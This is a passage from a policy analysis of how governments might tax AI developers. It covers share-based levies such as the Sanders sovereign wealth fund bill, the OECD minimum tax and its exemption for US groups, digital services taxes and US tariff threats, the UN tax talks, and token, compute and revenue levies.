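The same method would treat a newly profitable developer harshly. Anthropic's average past profit is negative, and the EU's rules would count that as zero. Its entire first profit would therefore be "excess", even if investors had waited years for it.

The normal-return formula would produce a similar error, because companies record most research spending as a cost instead of an asset. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion creating its models and $10 billion on equipment, and later earns $6 billion a year, a 10 percent return on the total. If its accounts show only the $10 billion of equipment as capital, a tax office that allows a 10 percent return would find $5 billion of excess profit where there is none. Officials could add past research back into the capital, but they would then have to decide how quickly an old model loses value.

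A base price would suit AI even less, because profits could rise sharply while prices fell. A barrel of oil in 1990 was much like a barrel in 1980, but new AI models replace old ones within months and often cost less to use. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### The case for taking shares

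Investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars because they expect large profits later. A government that owned some of the shares would have a claim on those profits without having to measure them first.

In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that the United States require companies that own generative AI to make a one-time transfer of shares to the government. They argue that the public has a claim because developers trained their models on people's writing, pictures and conversations, mostly without permission. The shares would also let displaced workers benefit from the technology that replaced them, and the government could use its shareholder votes to press companies on matters such as discrimination.

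A tax paid in shares has practical advantages. Large companies issue shares routinely, and the government would not have to wait years for a company to report a profit. Unlike a national tax on local profit, a share in the parent company also gives the government a claim on the whole group's profit, wherever the group reports it.

The idea that governments could own shares instead of taxing profit is older than the AI boom. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, traces it to the economist Dean Baker, who suggested replacing the corporate income tax with a government stake equal to the tax rate, currently 21 percent. Governments have also accepted taxes in kind. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court case about a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells.

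They insist that the tax apply only once because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government a majority stake, and they do not want it to control the companies. They leave the rate to politicians.

### Senator Sanders's bill

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which builds on Bearer-Friend and Polcz's work but goes much further. It would impose a 50 percent levy, paid in shares. According to a summary of the bill, the levy would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, AI data centers and computing infrastructure, or advanced robotics. These companies, and any that later grew large enough to qualify, would have to hand over the shares within 90 days.

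The shares would go into a national fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage it and vote the shares. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in direct payments to Americans. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start at $7 trillion, so the first payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

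To help the tax office find the companies that owe the tax, anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchase, much as employers report wages. But according to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, a company that failed to hand over its shares would owe only a $1 million fine in addition to the shares. That is too small to deter a company whose owners stand to lose hundreds of billions of dollars, so the government would need a court to order the company to issue the shares.

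Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The general idea has wider support. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public funds that own part of the AI industry, and according to Prospect, President Trump said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public".

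### How many shares make half

A company pays a tax in shares by creating new ones. If it has N shares and the government is to own a fraction s of the enlarged company, the number of new shares is

N × s / (1 − s).

| Government's part of the enlarged company | New shares per 100 existing shares | Left for existing owners |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 90% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 75% |
| 33.3% | 50 | 66.7% |
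| 50% | 100 | 50% |

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares worth $100 each. To give the government half of the company in new shares, it has to issue another billion. No money has come in or gone out, so the company is still worth $100 billion, but each share is now worth $50. An investor's 10 million shares now make up 0.5 percent of the company instead of 1 percent.

The table also shows that the government's stake depends on the wording of the law. The bill's summary describes the tax as "50% of all outstanding equity interests", while Sanders's office promises the public 50 percent ownership. If a company issued the government new shares equal to half of its existing ones, the government would own only a third of the company.

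### What the shares are worth to a government

A tax paid in shares avoids one of the worst problems of taxing wealth, which is valuing a company whose shares nobody trades. The government can collect a set percentage of the shares, such as half, without knowing what the company is worth.

Taking half of one part of a company is harder. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that such a company could move its AI into a separate entity and hand over shares in that entity. They warn that the company could then manipulate the value of those shares, because no outside investors would be watching. Sanders's bill would instead make companies split off their AI businesses completely within 90 days. That deadline seems far too short for a company like Alphabet, which uses AI in its search engine, advertising and email service.

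Shares also bring in no cash unless they pay dividends or are sold. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to get revenue and would gradually lose its stake. If Sanders's fund received no dividends and sold 5 percent of its shares every year to pay its own dividends, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. The remaining shares could still be worth more than the original holding if prices rose fast enough. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would have the fund borrow against its shares instead of trading them, which would raise money sooner but require the fund to pay interest.

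If the fund lost half its value, the annual payment would fall from about $1,000 to $500. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

The effect on investment depends on when a company qualifies. For a company that is already large, the tax works like Britain's in 1997. Its owners cannot undo their past investments, and anyone who buys new shares afterwards gets the full return on them, as long as the government doesn't repeat the tax. The owners of a start-up know in advance that they will lose half. If they need $110 million back from a $100 million investment, the company has to be worth $220 million. They would also have a strong reason to keep sales just below the threshold. If a company worth $5 billion had $199 million in sales, selling another $1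 million of AI services would cost its owners $2.5 billion.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would reduce investment and slow AI development, though they consider the harms of AI more serious. That may be a reasonable trade-off at a low rate, but a 50 percent tax could severely hurt new companies and might protect large ones from competition.

### Half of the shares but not half of the votes

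The bill would require companies to hand over shares "in exact proportion" to the kinds they already have. That would be difficult to apply to Anthropic, which planned to issue a single "Class F" share to a company its founders own. The share would carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no right to profit. If the government received half of the ordinary shares and nothing else, it would have about 25 percent of the votes. If it also received a second Class F share, and the two shares split that class's votes, it would have about 50 percent. A trust also elects most of Anthropic's directors through another special class of shares.

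Avi-Yonah thinks influence over the companies is the main reason to take shares, and he would prefer a "golden share", a special share that gives a government control rights regardless of how much of the company it owns. The US government received one in US Steel. A government could keep its golden share after selling all its other shares, but the golden share would not raise any money.

A government that owns half of a company has an interest in its profits. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy cites, argues that the government cannot stay neutral because it also regulates, investigates and buys from AI companies. Officials who delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of their own fund. Avi-Yonah adds that voters might blame the government for harm caused by a company it partly owns.

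### Would the courts allow it?

The US Constitution lets Congress tax, but it requires the government to pay a fair price when it takes property for public use. If a court ruled that the share levy was a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares, which would defeat the levy's purpose.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that issuing new shares dilutes existing ones but does not confiscate them. They think the bigger obstacle is that courts have distinguished money from specific property. A demand for money is a tax, but requiring a company to hand over a particular thing that money cannot easily replace looks like a taking. Investors often treat publicly traded shares as nearly the same as cash, but no court has decided whether to treat them that way for this purpose. The argument that shares are close to cash would be weaker for a private company.

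Courts also consider whether a levy applies broadly and whether it targets a particular kind of property. Sanders's bill covers one industry and takes one kind of property, so it looks more vulnerable in court than an ordinary profit tax. Letting companies choose between shares and cash of equal value might help, but the government would then have to value the companies.

The Constitution also requires "direct" taxes other than income taxes to raise money from each state in proportion to its population, which would be absurd for a tax on companies concentrated in California. The bill calls its levy an excise, presumably to avoid this rule, but courts consider what a tax does as well as what it is called. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider the meaning of "direct" far from settled. The companies would certainly sue, and a 50 percent levy would give them a strong reason to keep appealing.

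### A tax for the home country

Companies could also try to leave. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that if the United States taxes AI, development slows or "goes elsewhere". Sanders's bill would still tax a company that moved its legal home abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. Existing companies would probably still owe the tax under those rules, because they could hardly replace their managers and owners in 90 days. The rules would not apply to a new company started in London or Singapore.

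A foreign government has far less power over the shares. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and a German statute cannot make it issue stock. Germany could demand shares in a German subsidiary, but the group could arrange for that subsidiary to earn very little. Germany could also require shares in the parent company as a condition of doing business there. Anthropic would then have to weigh the value of its German customers against the value of the shares, and it would leave if Germany demanded anything close to half of the company.

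Even if several countries had that kind of power, they could not each take half of the same company. If the United States took half by doubling the share count, and the European Union then did the same, the European Union would own half, the American stake would fall to a quarter, and the original owners would keep a quarter.

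## How national tax offices reach multinational profits

Germany can tax whatever profit a Delaware company's group reports in Germany, though it cannot make the company issue shares. But the group has a lot of control over how much profit it reports there. Many governments now collect a minimum tax under coordinated national laws, and some governments tax revenue instead of profit because revenue is harder to move. The United States, home to most of the companies that an AI levy would target, has fought both kinds of tax.

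### A royalty for the model

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year in Germany through a German subsidiary, which spends $4 billion on computing, staff and marketing. German taxes on company profits total roughly 30 percent, so the subsidiary owes about $1.8 billion on its $6 billion profit.

Now suppose an affiliate in a country with a 5 percent tax owns the model's patents and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's answers. The affiliate charges the German subsidiary a royalty of $5.5 billion a year. The subsidiary's profit falls to $500 million and its tax to $150 million, while the affiliate pays $275 million in tax on the royalty. The group's customers, engineers and servers stay where they are, but its total tax falls from $1.8 billion to $425 million.

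The affiliate first has to get the weights from whoever trained the model. A group can arrange this early, when nobody can prove what the model will earn, for instance by having the affiliate pay part of the research costs. German officials can challenge the royalty, because tax rules require companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would. Officials can look up a market price for coffee or oil, but developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, so there is little to compare the royalty with.

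The group may not even need a German subsidiary, because a model can answer users in Munich without a physical presence in Germany. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains that a country's corporate income tax generally applies to a foreign company only if it has a physical presence there.

American multinationals reported $58.5 billion of profit in the Cayman Islands for 2017 and paid 0.1 percent tax on it, according to Clausing, Saez and Zucman's *Ending Corporate Tax Avoidance and Tax Competition* (2020). But profit that goes to a company's head office is just as hard for the customers' country to tax as profit in a haven. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate taxes in the United States, which generates less than half of its revenue.

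### A minimum tax made of national laws

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a plan for a 15 percent minimum tax on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Each country passes its own version of rules drafted at the OECD, and its own tax office, rather than an international one, collects the tax from companies in its jurisdiction.

The calculation is separate for each country where a group earns profit. Suppose a group reports $10 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and physical assets, the top-up is

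(15% − 5%) × $10 billion = $1 billion.

Three rules determine who may collect it.

| Rule | Who collects the $1 billion | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up | The country where the group reported the profit | First |
| Parent-country rule (officially the income inclusion rule) | The country of the group's parent company | If the low-tax country has no domestic top-up |
| Backstop (the undertaxed profits rule) | Other countries where the group operates | If the parent's country doesn't collect either |

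Countries that apply the backstop divide the money according to the group's staff and tangible assets in each of them. If Germany has 40 percent of the staff and 20 percent of the assets, it gets the average, 30 percent, or $300 million of a $1 billion total. It can collect this from the group's German subsidiary without sending officials to the low-tax country.

A low-tax country gains little by refusing to take part, because the group would still pay the $1 billion to other governments. OECD's *FAQs on Model GloBE Rules* confirms that the domestic top-up tax applies first, so the low-tax country can keep the whole sum by collecting it. Ireland, for example, has introduced such a tax. CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026) reports that more than 65 countries have begun implementing the 2021 agreement.

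This is probably the closest governments have come to taxing profit worldwide without a world tax office. But it sends little money to countries where AI companies have only users. A developer that serves Kenya from data centers in Virginia has almost no staff or equipment in Kenya, so Kenya's share under the backstop would be close to zero. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may own few data centers anywhere.

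### The exemption for American groups

In January 2026, the countries taking part in the OECD talks agreed to exempt US-based groups from the parent-country rule and the backstop. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) traces the exemption to a political agreement among the G7 countries in June 2025. After the G7 agreement, Congress dropped Section 899, a proposed provision that would have raised US taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair.

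The exemption covers financial years beginning in 2026 or later, according to EY (2026), and American groups still owe domestic top-ups. If the group in the example were American, the low-tax country could still collect the $1 billion, but if it chose not to, no other foreign country could use the minimum tax to collect it.

The United States might collect some of the money under its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits. Milin and Georges put that tax's rate at 12.6 to 14 percent in *The OECD's “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*. The lower rate matters less than the way the US tax combines profits from all foreign countries, which lets high taxes in one country make up for low taxes in another. Suppose the American group also earns $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 25 percent. It has then paid $3 billion on $20 billion of foreign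 profit, or 15 percent, so it owes no US minimum tax.

The exemption also protects profit that American companies report at home. Microsoft's and Amazon's tax rates would be higher under the minimum tax rules than the very low federal rates Ramzanali reports, because the rules count some tax that a company has only postponed. But if a group earned $100 billion in the United States and was taxed there at 10 percent under those rules, the backstop would have let other countries share $5 billion in tax, a possibility they gave up in January.

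Milin and Georges regret the arrangement but prefer it to a trade war or the end of the minimum tax. They note that dozens of countries, including many former tax havens, are keeping their domestic top-up taxes. This is a fair defense, but the former havens now have less reason to keep taxing American groups this way, because no other foreign government can collect the top-up if they stop.

A country qualifies for the exemption only if its corporate tax rate is at least 20 percent and it has meaningful minimum taxes on domestic and foreign profits. The United States is the only country on the list so far, and others can ask to join in 2027 and 2028. Governments will review the system by 2029. The exemption could lapse if Congress cut corporate taxes much further, but other governments would then face the same threats that led them to grant it.

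### Collecting in proportion to sales

Clausing and colleagues define a multinational's "tax deficit" as the difference between what it pays and what it would owe if every country applied a minimum rate. They want each government to collect the deficit of its own multinationals. In their example, Apple reports $10 billion of profit in Ireland, where it pays 5 percent, and $3 billion in Jersey, where it pays nothing. With a minimum rate of 21 percent, the United States would collect $1.6 billion on the Irish profit and $630 million on the Jersey profit. Clausing and colleagues estimated that such a tax would raise $432 billion for the United States over ten years, after subtracting the revenue from the weaker minimum tax it would replace.

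This depends on the home country wanting the money, so the plan includes defensive measures for when a country refuses to take part. Under one of these, which Saez and Zucman had described in *The Triumph of Injustice* (2019), any country can collect a share of a foreign company's tax deficit equal to that country's share of the company's sales.

Suppose an American developer has $100 billion in worldwide sales, including $8 billion in Germany. It reports $30 billion of profit in the United States, taxed at 21 percent, and $10 billion in a haven, taxed at 5 percent. Under a 15 percent minimum tax, its tax deficit is $1 billion. Germany has 8 percent of the sales, so it collects $80 million. A 25 percent minimum would add a deficit of $1.2 billion on the American profit and raise the deficit on the haven profit to $2 billion. Germany's share of the total would be $256 million.

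The developer would be unlikely to leave over sums like these. Even $256 million is about 3 percent of its German sales, and at its average profit margin those sales earn $3.2 billion. The proposal also lets governments collect when the parent country won't cooperate, and it rewards countries for having customers, who are harder to move than patents.

Double taxation is a serious problem, however. If the United States later collected the $1 billion itself, the developer would owe $1.08 billion on a $1 billion deficit unless one government credited what it had paid the other. Countries would also need to agree on where a sale takes place. For the Munich student's study assistant, Ireland could count the developer's sale as Irish because the software company that pays for the model is there, while Germany could count it as German because the user is there.

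Tax treaties are another obstacle. Most prevent a country from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a fixed place of business there. Clausing and colleagues say their plan for home countries violates no treaty, but a tax in proportion to sales could easily violate Germany's treaty with the United States. Germany would also need to know the developer's profits and taxes in every country. Large multinationals report these figures to their home tax office, which shares them with tax offices in other countries, but the United States could stop sharing them.

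A more ambitious idea is to ignore where a group reports its profit and divide the total among countries according to a formula. Under the approach in Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026), a country with 10 percent of a multinational's sales and 10 percent of its employees could tax 10 percent of its worldwide profit at whatever rate it likes. Paying a royalty to a subsidiary in a tax haven would not lower the group's tax, because payments within the group cancel out. Tax Justice Network, a campaign organization, estimates that dividing profit according to employees, sales and assets would have raised an extra $300 billion to more than $500 billion.

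The choice of formula greatly affects how much of an AI developer's profit each country can tax. If Germany had 8 percent of the developer's sales but only 1 percent of its staff, a formula based on sales alone would let it tax $3.2 billion of the $40 billion profit. Giving staff and sales equal weight would cut that to $1.8 billion.

### A progressive global corporate tax

The Windfall Trust proposes that countries build on the tax agreement they negotiated in 2021. Besides a minimum tax (Pillar Two), that agreement included Pillar One, which would let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profit based on where their customers are. Pillar One would cover 25 percent of residual profit, meaning profit above 10 percent of revenue.

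The trust proposes that, for the largest and most profitable companies, governments gradually raise the 25 percent share to 30, 40 or even 50 percent, and that they raise the minimum tax rate from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent. The tax is progressive because these companies would eventually pay more than the ordinary rate in most countries. The trust doesn't give a full set of brackets, but it suggests that a developer earning $100 billion a year might pay over 30 percent while a small business pays 20 percent. Each country would set its own rates for companies below the international threshold, which is €750 million of revenue for the present minimum tax.

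For enforcement, the trust relies on existing interlocking tax rules. Under a 25 percent minimum, if one country taxed a company at 15 percent, others could collect the remaining 10 points. The trust roughly estimates that this minimum would raise at least $400 billion more a year. Moving more profit to customers' countries can change total tax, although the trust says it would not. For example, total tax rises if profit moves from a country that taxes it at 5 percent to one that taxes it at 30 percent.

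The trust acknowledges that companies might split themselves up to stay below the thresholds. The tax could also hit a large company whose profits are not unusually high for the capital it uses, which is why windfall taxes often apply only to profits above a normal return. Hebous and Klemm (2026) support the general approach in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*. They consider special taxes on AI ill-suited and would rather tax unusually high profits across the digital economy and fix the cross-border rules.

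The main difficulty is the United States. Its 21 percent federal rate is below the proposed minimum, so the backstop would let other countries tax profit that American companies earn at home. The January exemption prevents them from doing so even with a 15 percent minimum. A higher minimum adopted without the United States would raise taxes on European and Asian groups but miss most of the profit of the American companies it was meant to reach. The trust accepts that the plan is not realistic in 2026 but argues that a crisis could change what governments will agree to, as the Second World War did.

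Pillar One has never taken effect, largely because of American objections. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that in October 2026 the countries in the talks asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work.

### Taxing revenue instead

Many countries introduced digital services taxes without waiting for Pillar One. These taxes take a few percent of the revenue that large companies earn locally from sources such as online advertising, marketplaces and user data. France charges 3 percent and Britain 2 percent, and both taxes apply regardless of where a company reports its profit.

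The table shows what Germany could collect each year from the developer with $8 billion of German sales. It assumes a 30 percent German tax rate wherever the method lets Germany tax profit directly. In the last column, the developer has the same sales but makes no profit anywhere.

| Method | With $40 billion of worldwide profit | With no profit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tax deficit, 15% minimum | $80 million | Nothing |
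| Share of the tax deficit, 25% minimum | $256 million | Nothing |
| Pillar One, 25% of residual profit | $180 million | Nothing |
| Pillar One, 50% of residual profit | $360 million | Nothing |
| All profit divided by sales | $960 million | Nothing |
| 3% tax on revenue | $240 million | $240 million |

A tax on revenue is the only one of these measures that would collect anything from a developer that makes a loss, which is also the main complaint against it. Enache (2026), in *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?*, calculates that a 3 percent revenue tax takes 12 percent of a company's profit at a 25 percent margin, but 60 percent at a 5 percent margin. Existing revenue taxes would also miss most AI revenue, because they rarely cover subscriptions or tokens.

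Economists disagree about who bears the cost of digital services taxes. Enache, an economist at Tax Foundation Europe, thinks customers mostly do, and notes that Apple, Amazon and Google passed on Britain's tax. EconoFact gives the opposing argument that a company has no reason to raise its price if serving one more customer costs it nothing. Under a 2 percent tax on revenue, the company keeps 98 percent of its revenue whatever price it sets, so the price that earned it the most before the tax still does afterwards. EconoFact considers the question unresolved.

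AI falls between these cases because every answer uses computing. Anthropic spent an average of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers in early 2026. If each extra sale costs a developer that much, a 3 percent revenue tax should affect prices about as much as an increase in that cost to 15.5 cents (15 divided by 0.97). In theory, the developer would bear most of the tax, but companies can add a visible surcharge to turn customers against the tax, as Google has done for advertisers.

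### Tariffs against digital taxes

The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. Fortune (2020) reported an early threat of $2.4 billion in tariffs on French cheese, wine and luxury goods. In 2021, Washington reached a truce with Britain and several other European countries that were waiting for Pillar One, but the truce has since lapsed. EconoFact reports that in August 2025 President Trump threatened countries that kept such taxes with new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips.

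Some countries gave way. India abolished its 6 percent levy on online advertising in April 2025, and New Zealand withdrew a planned tax in May. Canada announced at the end of June that it would repeal its tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and a day before the first payments were due.

The largest European taxes survived. The table combines those decisions with the list that the Tax Foundation published in 2026 and Enache's revenue figures.

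| Country | Rate | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | Latest annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | Kept | €1,042 million |
| France | 3% | Kept; lawmakers rejected a budget bill that would have doubled it | €891 million |
| Italy | 3% | Kept | €455 million |
| Spain | 3% | Kept | €410 million |
| Austria | 5% | Kept | €137 million |
| Turkey | 5% | Cut from 7.5% in 2026, with a further cut to 2.5% due in 2027 | €395 million |
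| Canada | 3% | Dropped | None |
| India | 6% | Dropped | None |
| New Zealand | 3% | Dropped before it began | None |

Each of the surviving taxes brings in less than 1 percent of its government's revenue.

The threats grew in 2026. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. In April, he threatened Britain with "a big tariff" (Lacey, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, 2026). In June, he threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026).

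Such a threat can work even if it is probably a bluff, as a rough calculation shows. Britain's tax raised £900 million in 2025, and Britain sells about £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a 100 percent tariff cost Britain a tenth of those sales, or £6 billion a year, keeping the tax would pay only if the government put the chance of the tariff below 15 percent. The court ruling probably made the threat less credible, because the president now has to rely on other trade laws, some of which require an investigation first or limit how long a tariff can last.

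On November 21, 2026, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a 3 percent digital tax to help pay for the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget. *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from digital services in the EU, and that negotiators hope to discuss the detailed law in 2027. The technology industry is campaigning against the tax, as Stanciuc reports in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (2026). On December 4, the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the tax small change for the technology companies and urged leaders not to back down, according to *數位稅*, published by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

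A joint tax would make it harder for Washington to target one country at a time, although it could still choose products that hurt particular members, such as French wine. The tax would raise modest sums. Estimates for a similar EU proposal in 2018 ranged from €1.3 billion to €5 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the annual budget that Costa proposes. The 2018 plan never won the unanimous support it needed.

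### The talks at the United Nations

Developing countries have long complained that rich countries write the tax rules at the OECD. Since 2025, governments have been negotiating a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on settling tax disputes. They aim to finish in 2027. The United States does not take part, according to IISD, a research institute that covers the meetings.

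At the fifth session, in New York in August 2026, delegates had draft texts of all three agreements for the first time. The services protocol matters most for AI. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) explains that the draft would give countries a new right to tax income from automated digital services and would use a ranked list of connections to decide which country may exercise it. Delegates broadly supported a ranking because it would prevent two countries from claiming the same income, but they have not agreed on the order.

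Countries also disagree about whether to tax the full payment or only the profit in it. Taxing the full payment is simple and leaves companies no profit to shift, but many OECD countries consider it unacceptable. To tax only the profit, countries must work out how much of it arose in each country, and the draft protocol calls only for "a reasonable allocation of profits". Switzerland and France called that unworkable, and Kenya thought companies would abuse it. The official leading the protocol talks said countries would vote if they could not reach consensus. Some European delegates responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions apply to their existing treaties.

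A sixth session opened in Nairobi on November 30. According to the running updates in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), delegates spent part of the first week on harmful tax practices. India proposed defining these by whether they distort taxation across borders or reduce what another country can tax, and countries from several regions supported the proposal. African countries wanted governments to promise to adopt measures against such practices, while Mexico, Switzerland, Spain and others preferred a promise to explore such measures. The draft does not require countries to end their existing harmful practices.

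Even a strong services protocol would have limited effect on American developers, because it could not change treaties with the United States without American consent. Germany would still need that consent before it could tax the business profits of an American developer with no German office. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have no income tax treaty with the United States, so they can already tax such a developer under their own laws. For them, the protocol would mainly provide common rules and ensure that they did not face any American retaliation alone.

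## Tokens, computation and revenue as things to tax

A levy on the use of AI avoids the dispute over where a developer earned its profit. Germany could charge it whenever someone in Germany pays to use a model, much as it charges VAT, and could collect even from a developer that reported a loss. The levy could fall on the tokens a model processes, on the computing operations needed to process them, or on the money customers pay. All three usually grow as people use more AI, but more efficient models need fewer operations per token, and price cuts reduce the revenue from each token.

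### What a token count measures

Developers already count tokens to bill for them. In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, gave this as a reason to tax tokens. But a token is not a standard unit like a liter or a kilowatt-hour. Every model uses a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces, and tokenizers differ. One might keep "taxation" whole while another splits it into "tax" and "ation". A developer that owed a fixed amount per token could therefore cut its tax by making its tokens longer.

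The token count also depends on the language, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. If a letter came to 1,000 tokens in English but 2,500 in Burmese, a tax per token would be two and a half times as high for the Burmese version. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages and model families. They worry less about differences between tokenizers, because they expect the tax to push developers toward efficient ones that save energy.

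Before they answer, many models write reasoning that users never see. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token reply, a per-token tax on everything it wrote is 26 times as high as a tax on the reply alone. A tax law would have to specify which tokens count, and tax officials would need a way to check the developer's figures.

### Why a charge on operations shrinks

An operation is a single step of arithmetic on a chip, such as one multiplication. Unlike tokens, operations do not depend on how a developer splits text. A charge on operations could also cover training new models, which a tax on tokens sold to customers misses. Irwin and colleagues accept that such a charge may be easier to audit than a token tax.

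They object that a tax on computation would shrink as models improved. In their example, a model needs F operations to write the 1,000 tokens of code for a website. The developer then improves the model so that it needs only F/2. The customer gets the same website and the model replaces the same amount of human work, but the tax falls by half. If the number of operations halved every year, the government would collect only an eighth as much per website after three years.

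Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would stay the same, because the number of tokens has not changed. That is true of a fixed charge per token. But they define their tax as a percentage of the customer's bill, so it would fall if competition forced the developer to cut its price when its costs fell. The table shows how the tax on one million such websites changes, assuming an original price of $10 per million tokens. Each levy raises $500 at the start.

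| Levy | Before the improvement | After, if the price stays the same | After, if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on operations | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| 50 cents per million tokens | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 5% of the bill | $500 | $500 | $250 |

A government that mainly wants to save electricity might prefer the charge on operations, because it rewards efficiency. It would still have to decide which operations to tax. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks whether the law would cover a chip that draws a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. He expects that companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, and that a broad one would tax everything with a processor.

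### A fixed charge or a percentage

Digital Today reports that in May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers. He expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which would require taxing at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year. A tax at the 50-cent ceiling would be a much larger share of the price of a cheap model than of an expensive one.

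| Price per million tokens | Tax | Tax as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 cents | 5% |
| $2 | 50 cents | 25% |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 100% |

A fixed charge also takes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. If competition cut the price of a model from $10 to 50 cents, a 50-cent tax would rise from 5 to 100 percent of the price without a vote in Congress.

Cuban wants the tax to encourage companies to use less electricity, and it would give them a reason to use fewer tokens. But it would make small models less attractive compared with large ones. A $10 model costs 20 times as much as a 50-cent model before the tax, but only 10.5 times as much after it. Cheap models usually need less computing per token, so some customers might switch to models that use more power.

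Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, objected that companies already have enough reason to be efficient and that the tax would make foreign models more attractive. Cuban's plan exempts open-source models, which would probably make foreign models even more attractive, since a company could avoid the tax by running a free Chinese model.

Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data", according to Bloomberg Government. He gave no exact rate. If a unit of data means a token, a tax of even a hundredth of a cent per unit would come to $100 per million tokens, ten times the price of the model that costs $10 per million tokens.

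A percentage tax avoids these problems because the amount owed rises and falls with the price. Under the 10 percent rate that Irwin and colleagues use as an example, a developer that charged $1 would owe 10 cents, whether the dollar bought one token or a million. Their token tax is therefore a revenue tax on one way of selling AI, although Ramzanali lists token taxes and AI revenue taxes as separate options.

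Some people in the industry have also endorsed a percentage tax. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, although he said it was against his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its token use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports both statements.

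A tax on revenue misses AI that companies give away, such as search engine answers funded by advertising. It is also hard to apply when AI is part of a larger product. If a company sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month, it can reduce its tax by attributing $2 of the price to the assistant instead of $10.

### Casar's tax on tokens or sales

Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on August 6. Under the bill, a company would owe the larger of two charges. According to the legislation tracker PRIA, these would start at 2 percent of the market value of the tokens the company processes and 3 percent of its AI sales, including some deals with related companies.

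Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent, by a measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to local governments, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as child care and construction.

In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said the two charges would keep companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. A company that charged for each finished task instead of selling tokens would still owe the tax on its sales. But making tokens longer would not help a company even under the token charge alone, because each longer token would have a higher market value.

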